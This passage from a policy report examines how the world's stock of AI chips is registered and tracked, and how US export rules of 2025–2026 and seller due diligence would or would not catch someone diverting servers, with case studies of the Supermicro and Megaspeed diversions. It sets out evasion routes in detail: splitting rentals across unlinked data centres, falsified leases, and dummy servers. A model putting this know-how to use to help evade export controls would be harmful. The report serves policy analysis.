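Keeping accounts for every owner would require a chip registry, a shared record of each chip and who has it. Aarne and Petrie describe one in a proposal for governing AI chips through a tamper-resistant security processor attached to each chip. In *Part III* (2025), their report on international uses of the idea, they also want to register chips that lack such a processor, along with data centres, chip factories and the machines that make chips. Registering the machines would make it harder for a country to build an unregistered chip factory.

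Each registry entry would start with the chip's identity, preferably a number that can be read from the chip itself, because a serial number on a label is easy to copy. The factory would create the entry when the chip passes its final test. If entries were created only at the first sale, chips smuggled out of the factory before then would never be recorded.

The seller and the buyer would both have to confirm each transfer of ownership, and the chip would stay on the seller's account until the buyer did so. This would give a server maker a strong reason to care whether a customer is real, because it would remain answerable for the chips if a shell company disappeared without confirming the transfer. Repairs need entries too, since replacing a failed accelerator changes the contents of a registered server.

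Owners need to provide evidence that chips have been retired, because there are 800 fleets' worth of old chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. They also suggest that devices log when they are switched off, so that an inspector could ask about any long period offline.

The registry's staff would then check the entries against records that the owners don't control: the packager's count of finished chips, customs records of chips crossing the border, and inspectors' findings from site visits. Aarne and Petrie rely on random on-site inspections, which require a registry because inspectors need a list of chips to sample from.

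Much of the data needed to count chips already exists, since server makers can link chips to servers by serial number. But each company keeps its own records in its own format, and nobody is obliged to tell the chip designer when a server is sold for the second or third time. Diverted chips usually become untraceable at these later sales.

### Chips made under a false description

A registry would miss accelerators that the foundry did not know were accelerators. A front company could pose as a chip designer, order its own processor and understate its capabilities. The finished chips would not appear in the sales of Nvidia or any other known designer, so an estimate like Epoch's would miss them too. Designing a processor costs far more than buying 750 finished ones, so this route would suit states and large companies but not criminal groups.

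The United States tried to close the route with its January 2025 rule for foundries and packagers, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why the earlier guidance had failed. That guidance told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the performance limit, and a customer could order a die below the transistor threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts sometimes barred the foundry from looking at the design file. BIS wrote that the risk of false descriptions was "not hypothetical", because it had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

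The rule therefore reversed the burden of proof by presuming that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip until someone trustworthy shows otherwise. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describe ways to overcome the presumption. An approved or authorised designer could attest that the chip's performance was below the limits. Alternatively, a foundry that packaged the chip itself outside the embargoed countries, or an approved packager, could verify that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

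Approved designers are companies that US agencies have vetted. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet, and a separate list had 24 approved packagers. Officials judge new applicants on their ownership, export control record, history of buying advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion, so a newly created shell company would have little evidence to offer.

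Authorised status is provisional. To hold it, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in an embargoed country, and give the foundry information about itself. The foundry records on a vetting form, for instance, whether the final destination is a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Every quarter, the foundry then reports to BIS who the designer is, which restricted chips the designer bought and how many.

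From a set date, a designer can stay authorised only if it has applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security first chose 13 April 2026. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 and estimated that the delay would lead to 20 more approved designers.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, best known for limiting remote computing, also removed the two transistor-counting routes for designers located in, or owned from, countries that the US treats as higher risk. According to the National Law Review, these countries now include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and foundries must check the designer's location and its ultimate parent separately. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise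 describes the change as narrowing the options for designers that are neither approved nor authorised.

A foundry or packager now needs a licence to send restricted data-centre chips anywhere in the world if the designer has neither status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and the listed allied countries cannot become authorised. Israeli companies, for example, face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

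The change is large for an unknown company in Singapore that wants its own advanced chip. In October 2026 a foundry could clear the order if the transistor count was low enough. Now BIS has to examine the company first or license the shipment. This does little to stop a front company with good paperwork and an address in an allied country, but the company must at least give its name to the foundry, which must pass it on to BIS.

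The rule does not give BIS a count of world production, because the quarterly reports cover authorised designers and exempt the approved ones, which sell most of the world's accelerators. BIS therefore learns most about small designers it doesn't know, which makes sense for catching front companies. To complete the first line of a material balance, it would still need production figures from approved designers such as Nvidia.

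### Chips that are already out there

Registering only new chips would leave out existing chips equivalent to tens of millions of H100s. The most ambitious plan for registering them comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want an international halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China under which governments would find existing chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory.

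The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) of chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. To find the chips, governments would combine supply-chain records with mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power-use monitoring, whistleblower reports and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities.

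Sixteen H100e is a very low limit. By Epoch's conversion, a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a standard server with eight of them comes to 20 and would have to move to a monitored site. Two servers with eight H200s each come to exactly 16 and could stay where they are. By the earlier figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, those two servers would run about 30 agents. A fleet of 750 H100s would be plainly illegal in a single warehouse, but if it were spread over 94 rooms with up to eight chips in each, no room would exceed the limit, and the fleet would be legal unless inspectors treated the rooms as one linked installation.

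The scheme was designed to prevent large training runs, not to stop this attacker. A developer needs thousands of chips for such a run, so a few dozen stray accelerators do not threaten that goal. Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive, and that governments would need them if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running.

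Scher and colleagues also argue against leaving old chips alone, even if new production will soon dwarf them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. This is clearly right for a fleet of fixed size. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips sold by the end of 2025 will be 38 percent of the total a year later and 15 percent after two years. But except for those that wear out, the 22 million H100e will still be there, enough for 29,000 fleets.

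Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic about finding the chips. They propose a census based on chip makers' records and any existing government registries, and think it could reach very high coverage fairly easily. A few multinational companies hold the vast majority of the chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export rules already require these companies to keep records.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, although it infers each owner's share from analysts' estimates, company accounts and capital spending. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports another Epoch estimate, that the United States received about 72 percent of the computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 percent. One cooperative government could therefore count most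 of the world's stock of AI chips by writing to a few dozen companies.

How much of the chip stock a census needs to cover depends on its purpose. A census that found 97 percent of the stock at the end of 2025 would miss 660,000 H100e. For a treaty on training, that is a serious worry only if much of the missing stock is in one place. For an attacker who needs 750 chips, the missing stock would be enough for 880 fleets of that size. It would also include the chips of nearly everyone who had a reason not to answer, so it would not be a random sample.

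Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power. They think this would rarely matter, because their security processors would also protect the weights of powerful models from theft. That protection doesn't help against an attacker who has already stolen the weights or downloaded a model that its developer published.

### False records and missing ones

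A registry depends on honest entries, and a government can order the companies under its control to lie. Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be hard to reach perfect coverage or to prove that no government has a secret data centre. They settle for reducing the unaccounted computing power to the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

Imported chips are harder to lie about than domestically made ones, because a government that buys accelerators from abroad cannot alter the records of the designer, the foundry or the memory maker, which may be in three different countries. The government could still claim that a chip is in a university when it is really in a military bunker, but inspectors would know from the records that the chip was made and could ask to see it. This protection disappears if one country designs, manufactures and packages its own chips, because its government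 could then falsify every record in the chain.

For that case, Aarne and Petrie suggest relying on intelligence agencies, which have found undeclared nuclear sites for international inspectors. Agencies could look for unexplained buildings, watch for researchers who suddenly change their behaviour, and investigate companies that look like fronts. These methods work better against a national programme with hundreds of staff than against a few server rooms.

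Chips sold before the registry existed raise a different problem, because they have no entry to falsify. An investigator who found a rack of unregistered H100s in 2028 could not tell from the missing entry whether the owner had hidden them or had bought them in 2024, before there was a registry. If the last unregistered chips were sold at the end of 2026 and lasted six years, waiting for them to wear out would take until about 2032. Mandatory reporting, which Scher and colleagues include in their scheme, would work sooner. After the deadline for declaring old chips, possessing an undeclared rack would itself be a violation, so the investigator would not have to prove where it came from.

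## What sellers and data centres must check and report

The United States has no chip registry, so it relies on the companies that sell accelerators and the data centres that house them to notice suspicious buyers. Their main tool is customer due diligence, which means finding out who owns and controls a buyer and who will use the accelerators.

### What an order reveals

A seller who receives an order for 750 H100s should check how the buyer will pay for the chips and where it will run them. At $25,000 each, the chips cost about $19 million, and running them takes 1.1 to 1.3 MW, including cooling. A company with annual sales of $5 million would have to explain who is paying, perhaps an investor or a large customer. It should also be able to show a lease, an electricity contract and a cooling system that fit the order. If it can't say where the servers will be installed, it may be buying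 them for someone else.

Network equipment is harder to interpret. A customer who orders 94 servers and no switches probably isn't planning a large training run, unless the switches are coming from another supplier. But a reseller, an ordinary business with many small customers, or an attacker running separate copies of a finished model could place the same order.

Sellers can also watch how fast a customer's orders grow. They should call a customer who bought one server last year and wants ninety this year. But the market more than doubles every year, so many honest start-ups' orders will grow this fast too.

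The real owner is the hardest thing to establish, because a front company exists to hide it. Sometimes the seller already has the evidence. Cadence Design Systems, a US maker of chip-design tools, admitted in July 2025 that it had sold to a Chinese military university through an alias, Central South CAD Center. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, Cadence had reason to know of the link, because equipment supplied to the alias was on the university's campus and the two organisations shared staff. The bureau fined the company $95 million. Cadence was not selling accelerators, but a front company buying them for an attacker would also need a delivery address and people to run the machines.

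These checks work best on large orders. Eight H200s cost around $200,000, which many small companies can afford, so a seller has little reason to question an order of that size.

### Warning signs that BIS has named

BIS uses the term "red flag" for a fact that should make an exporter stop and ask questions. It has named several in its recent rules and guidance.

| Warning sign | Where BIS named it |
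|---|---|
| The data centre is larger than 10 MW | Guidance of May 2025, as a reason for closer scrutiny |
| The data centre trains models for companies from embargoed countries | Guidance of May 2025 |
| The chips' final destination is a freight forwarder, or the customer seems to be overpaying | Vetting form for foundries, January 2025 |
| A company on a US restricted list owns a significant minority of the buyer | Ownership rule of September 2025, later suspended |
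| The data centre cannot or will not describe its customer checks | Remote-access rule of November 2026 |

The 10 MW figure cited in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) corresponds to roughly 6,000 to 7,000 H100s. It directs sellers' attention to sites big enough for serious training and away from a 750-chip fleet, which needs about a tenth of that power.

The September 2025 ownership rule also went beyond warnings by automatically extending restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on two US lists, one for security risks and one for military users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule that November. The suspension ends on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extends it.

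The third row of the table is the most useful for finding attackers in general, because a freight forwarder's address or an inflated price is suspicious whatever the buyer's nationality. The other rows mostly concern China and other embargoed countries, or the size of the site.

### Earlier plans for checking cloud customers

Until recently, US export controls largely did not cover rented computing power. WilmerHale quotes BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips therefore rented them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and perhaps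 a third a year later.

Under the first plans to check cloud customers, the cloud companies would do the checking. Following an executive order of October 2023, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Heim and colleagues proposed their licence checks by compute providers in the same year. The department had not finished its rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

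That proposal came closer to covering the attacker in this report than anything since, because it applied to foreign customers from every country and hacking was one of its main concerns. But its reporting requirement covered only training. An attacker who uploaded and ran a stolen model would have had to pass the identity check, but the provider would not have had to report the activity.

Congress then tried to bring remote access under export law. The House passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, who argued that China could "access our tech through the cloud", as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports. The bill had not become law when BIS acted on its own in November 2026.

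BIS had already tried a narrower approach in January 2026, when it made H200s and similar chips eligible for licensed sale to China. To get a licence, an exporter must show that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that the exporter must also list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, and verify limits on remote access and on transfers of model weights. These conditions moved the duty to ask about cloud users from the cloud company to the chip seller, and the November rule extended that duty to data centres around the world.

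### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. "Interim final" means the rule applies while the public can still comment on it. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

Under its main provision, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain foreign data centres. The requirement applies if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or in 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based there. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the restriction applies to data centres inside the embargoed countries,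 but the law firms that have analysed the rule agree that it applies to data centres in any foreign country.

The limit applies to the combined computing power that all these companies receive. A data centre with twenty Chinese customers, each renting 40 H100s, would exceed the limit. BIS decides on licence applications case by case.

The duties continue after the sale. If a data centre later starts to serve restricted companies above the limit, its operator needs authorisation, even if someone else imported the chips. Exporters must warn their customers about this requirement. Data centres that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule does not define "significant", although A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it may mean more than 12 million TPP.

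One exemption covers data centres that provide computing power to restricted companies only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. Systems that generate text or software do not qualify. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, but the same chips could later run a language model, and a report filed at the time of sale would not show the change.

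BIS also reinterpreted an older control. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for" a company based in a restricted country. BIS now says this always included chips in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. The control would therefore cover a site with only 100 H100s if a Chinese company rented 60 of them. BIS advises companies that have broken the control to report themselves, and the National Law Review says many firms in the region will be surprised to learn that their past business was illegal.

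Nvidia seems to have anticipated the change. Earlier in November, it told data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

### What 12 million TPP buys

Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP shows how many chips it takes to exceed it. For the H100, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758, so it takes 758 chips. The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. For this chip, 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 is about 333.3, so it takes 334.

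| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 GB300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The figures come from the National Law Review, whose writers derived them from the manufacturers' performance claims.

These fleets have equal TPP, but some would let an attacker run far more agents than others. Based on the Artificial Analysis test on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 94 H200 servers, just below the limit, would run about 1,400 agents, while three GB300 racks, also below it, would run about 18,500. More careful tuning might improve the H200 result, but tuning alone could not close the gap.

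A campaign like GTG-1002's would need 8 to 104 B300s, or 0.4 to 5.6 million TPP, depending on the model. Three times the load would need nearly 17 million TPP with Kimi K3, which exceeds the limit, but would still fit on one server with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A Chinese group using DeepSeek V4 Pro could therefore rent enough hardware from one large foreign data centre without its rental alone bringing the data centre near the limit.

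### What a seller has to know

A seller breaks the main provision only if it has "knowledge" of where the computing power is going. Under US export rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, but a seller who asked no questions could still try to plead ignorance. The November rule makes that defence much harder to use.

To show that it lacks knowledge, the seller must obtain information from the data centre about the checks it runs on its customers. Those checks must establish whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping.

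Holland & Knight explains that the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A server maker may therefore need to ask a data centre about its customers' own customers.

The presumption should work well against data centres that want more chips, since they now lose the order if they don't answer. A data centre that has already bought all its chips has less to lose by refusing, although it would still need BIS's authorisation to start serving restricted companies above the limit. The presumption also doesn't address false answers. A seller is in a stronger legal position when a data centre completes the form with false owners than when it admits it doesn't know who its owners are.

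### Licences by destination

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. It reviews applications case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own export controls. The government can add more countries. It may also impose import restrictions or put companies on its restricted list in response to governments that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA.

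Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, provided the supplier reports the transactions. Each monthly report is due on the first business day of the following month and, as the National Law Review sets out, must give:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's export classification, name and stock code
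- its TPP, the quantity and the date.

The list does not include serial numbers. If investigators later found one of these servers in another country, they could use the report to confirm that someone had sold that model in that quantity, but not that this was the same machine. The reports also cover only US-owned buyers in five countries. BIS would get a partial record of shipments to some of the buyers it trusts most, in countries it distrusts, and no record of a sale to an unknown company in Germany.

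The law firms differ over the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight lists the country's licence requirement as new, with an exception for preapproved buyers. A&O Shearman describes the requirement as a remnant of older controls and ties it to a separate rule from July 2026. BIS's announcement from that month supports A&O Shearman's account. It moved the UAE into a more favourable group of countries and approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. The November rule seems to preserve the requirement for everyone else. An unapproved buyer in Dubai therefore has to apply for a licence, and BIS presumes it will grant one.

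### Whether the rule would catch an attacker

The rule's authors wanted to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, so it is unsurprising that its coverage of attackers is uneven.

| Who wants the chips | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company renting 800 H100s from one data centre in Germany | A licence to supply the data centre |
| The same company renting 400 from each of two unlinked data centres | No licence, unless other restricted customers push a site over the limit or the company uses more than half of one |
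| A criminal group without ties to a restricted country, renting 800 in Germany | No licence |
| A company with unknown owners importing one server into Malaysia | Normally a licence |
| A US-owned company importing the same server | A monthly report |
| Anyone renting chips in the United States | Nothing |

The last row follows from the law's scope. Chips in a US data centre have not left the country, so export rules on foreign data centres do not apply to them. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered the operators of US data centres.

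A criminal group that rents servers in an unrestricted country might still be noticed, because the supplier has to ask about the data centre's customer checks. But those checks are only meant to identify owners in restricted countries. A data centre complies with the rule once it confirms that a customer is a Romanian company with Romanian owners, even if it doesn't know what the company does. A group that owns its servers is even harder to detect, because it has no customers and so no customer checks for the supplier to ask about.

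The ownership checks are meant to find cases such as a front company that hides a Chinese owner. How often they succeed will depend on how carefully data centres investigate, and a data centre that earns millions from a customer has little reason to investigate carefully. BIS can also write to a company and require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that chips will end up serving restricted companies, which lets it act on intelligence the seller does not have. This power would not help against a purely criminal buyer, because the risk has to involve a restricted country.

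The licences for the five countries are broader because they cover buyers of any nationality. The rule also abolished an earlier exception for small orders, so even a single server would normally need approval. This is probably the rule's best chance of alerting officials to an unknown attacker, but it works only in countries that BIS chose for their history of diversion to China, and an attacker can run a model from almost anywhere.

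### Splitting purchases

BIS anticipated that companies would spread their computing power over several sites, so the 12 million limit applies to "linked data centres" as if they were one. According to Holland & Knight, sites count as linked when a physical or digital network lets them operate as a single pool. A&O Shearman adds that sharing workloads or balancing resources between sites is enough to link them.

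For training, this closes most of the gap, because a company that wants to train one model at two sites has to link them, and linked sites share a single limit. Inference doesn't need the link, so a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and run separate copies of a model at each. It would then have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the limit, without any provider exceeding it. It is unclear whether the sites would count as linked if the customer divided the work among them with its own software. Even if they did, each provider would see only its own share and could honestly tell its supplier that it was below the limit.

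The January 2025 rule, which BIS never enforced, instead let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that this limit applied regardless of the number of shipments. A buyer therefore could not have avoided it by splitting an order into smaller deliveries, but might have avoided it by splitting the order among several companies if nobody discovered their common owner.

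An attacker with no ties to a restricted country has no limit to stay under, so the only reason to split an order would be to avoid attention. To find the pieces, someone would have to compare buyers across many sellers and look for shared owners, addresses or bank accounts. Competing sellers do not normally share customer lists. BIS could compare buyers using the ownership details in its monthly reports and licence applications, but it would need those details from many more countries than it has now.

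### Cost and confidentiality

Holland & Knight expects the rule to place "a significant new compliance burden" on companies throughout the supply chain. For large sales, the cost is easy to justify. If a thorough investigation of a buyer costs $100,000, it adds about half a percent to the price of 758 H100s, which is about $19 million. Penalties can be much larger. In 2026 the engineering company Bosch agreed to pay BIS half the value of its illegal sales to the Chinese company Huawei, even though it had reported itself. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay twice the value of the goods it had shipped, the legal maximum. At those rates, the penalty on a $19 million sale would be $9.5 million or $38 million, so the investigation would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of the smaller penalty by about one percentage point.

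The objection is much stronger for small sales, where the same investigation would raise the price of a server with eight H200s by half. Sellers will do less for such orders, perhaps searching ownership records and asking a few questions about the site. That is reasonable for preventing large-scale diversion to China, but it means the orders a small attacker would place get the lightest checks.

Sellers also risk less by selling to an attacker than to a Chinese front company. The penalties apply to exports that break the rules, and selling a server to an unknown criminal in an unrestricted country usually breaks none of them. A seller might still worry about its reputation, but it would have no legal reason to pay for extra checks.

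Confidentiality is a more awkward problem. A data centre may be reluctant to share customer details with its suppliers, since some suppliers also do business with its rivals. It may also have promised its customers secrecy or be subject to local privacy law. The presumption of knowledge applies equally to a data centre that is hiding a Chinese customer and one that is legally barred from answering.

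The rule's wording leaves some room for compromise, because it requires information about the data centre's checks and whether any customer has owners in a restricted country. A data centre might be able to provide this without handing over its full customer list, or an independent auditor could examine the list and give the seller only the result. Either arrangement would protect the data centre's business, but it would keep the names from sellers and officials who might recognise the same buyer in two places.

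## How diverted servers have been found, and how many are missed

Front companies have already tried to get past sellers' checks, mostly while buying servers for customers in China. Court records and press investigations show who became suspicious in each case, how long officials took to act and what the inspections missed. Many of the details are still allegations that no court has ruled on.

### Supermicro and the dummy servers

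The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected to the company with conspiring to divert servers to China: its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a general manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

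The scheme relied on a pass-through company, a firm that buys hardware as the declared end user and passes it to someone else. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. The servers allegedly went through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

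Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that most of these servers ended up in China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went there. For its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of Company-1's servers went to China.

According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, Company-1 spent $99.7 million in the 2024 financial year, which made it Supermicro's 11th-largest customer. Supermicro's compliance team noticed the growth in its orders, held up shipments and, in late 2024, began an audit.

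The holds did not last, and *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts the claim that Liaw and Chang worked to get them removed. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. Asking where the servers would run was a good check, but it relied on information from the people under suspicion.

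A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes, because the real servers had already gone to China. Sun told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. According to Gerut's account of the indictment, the Supermicro employee responsible for the audit was off site at the time, being entertained at Company-1's expense.

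With eight chips each, 2,107 servers would contain nearly 17,000 accelerators, worth more than $500 million at the average price implied by Epoch's figures for the case. A company that had bought them to rent out computing power would lose money every day they stayed in their boxes. An auditor who found them in a warehouse should therefore have been worried before checking whether they were real.

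The Commerce Department sent its own inspector in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), surveillance cameras filmed Sun and others swapping serial-number stickers on 18 December, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an employee of the buyer's law firm. Prosecutors announced the charges three months later.

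The indictment dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Supermicro's staff therefore began their audit about a year into the scheme, the government inspector arrived after 26 months, and the charges came after 29 months. Investigators may have been watching for some time before they acted openly, but by then Company-1 had bought nearly all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers.

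The timing of the orders was another warning sign. New US export restrictions were due to start on 13 May 2025, and in January Liaw texted a Company-1 executive that they needed to speed up shipments before then. The $510 million in servers was diverted in the weeks around that date. Honest buyers also hurry to order before a new rule takes effect, so a rush alone proves little, but a seller could reasonably use it to decide which customers to visit first.

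Only Sun has admitted guilt. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that a court filing revealed the plea the next day. EconoTimes describes a plea agreement dated 12 November, which requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is set for September 2027.

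Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it does not establish Liaw's part in it or how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains a fugitive. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that further investigation traced the servers through a company in Thailand to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

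Supermicro (2026) told its shareholders and partners that it was a victim of schemes that "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". If the indictment is accurate, that is fair to the compliance team, which was right to be suspicious, but some of its senior colleagues were helping the customer. An attacker buying servers for a hacking operation would probably have no such help, so a hold on the order might be enough to stop the purchase.

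### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, also attracted attention because of how much it bought. Shilov, summarising a New York Times investigation in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, reports that Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit created by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm. In 2024 this almost unknown company committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips within a year.

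US officials noticed Megaspeed fairly early. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring of possible chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed in person, which Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* also reports. The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

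Journalists reported a gap of about 50,000 GPUs between Megaspeed's imports, worth at least $4.6 billion, and Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips might be in China, but they might also be at sites Nvidia had not visited, in storage, or with a lawful buyer elsewhere in the region. Some of the gap could also come from counting errors, since Nvidia catalogued servers and racks, and its total of 86,000 GPUs was converted from those counts.

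In December 2025 Nvidia said that its internal review had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed six months earlier. This doesn't contradict the statement, because a seller can drop a customer over unconfirmed doubts. But outsiders learned that the sales had stopped only in November 2026, and anyone who relied on the December statement would have thought Nvidia had no concerns. A supplier's public reassurance is therefore weak evidence that all of a customer's chips are in place.

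Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers, and its connection to China may have a lawful explanation. UA.News cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer, and until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent chips in Malaysia without breaking US export rules. Having Chinese customers is therefore not evidence that the hardware itself has moved.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes an investigation by Malaysia's trade ministry into whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported any of the hardware it had imported. After months of work, the ministry still could not say whether any had left the country. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that it had. Malaysia began requiring permits to export US-developed AI chips only in July 2025, so officials have no permits to check for earlier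 shipments.

Singapore's police opened their own investigation in December 2025. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired a US law firm to inventory its GPUs, but did not say how many it owned. The Commerce Department has put Megaspeed on a restricted list, but two years after the inquiry began, no authority has announced charges or publicly found a violation. It was evidently much easier to suspect the company early on than to find out where 50,000 chips are.

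### Smaller cases

A separate case in Singapore, now involving six companies and five people, concerns 917 servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Prosecutors say that two companies bought the servers from a local firm, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, and that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to crimes by Aperia. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300, or an average of about 180 per transaction. A single order of that size would not stand out at a large distributor, but 41 of them within ten months form a pattern.

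Singapore has also investigated Supermicro. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that the company had given only limited cooperation, while Supermicro said it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. A country investigating diverted servers may depend on a foreign manufacturer's sales records, and it cannot easily force the manufacturer to provide them.

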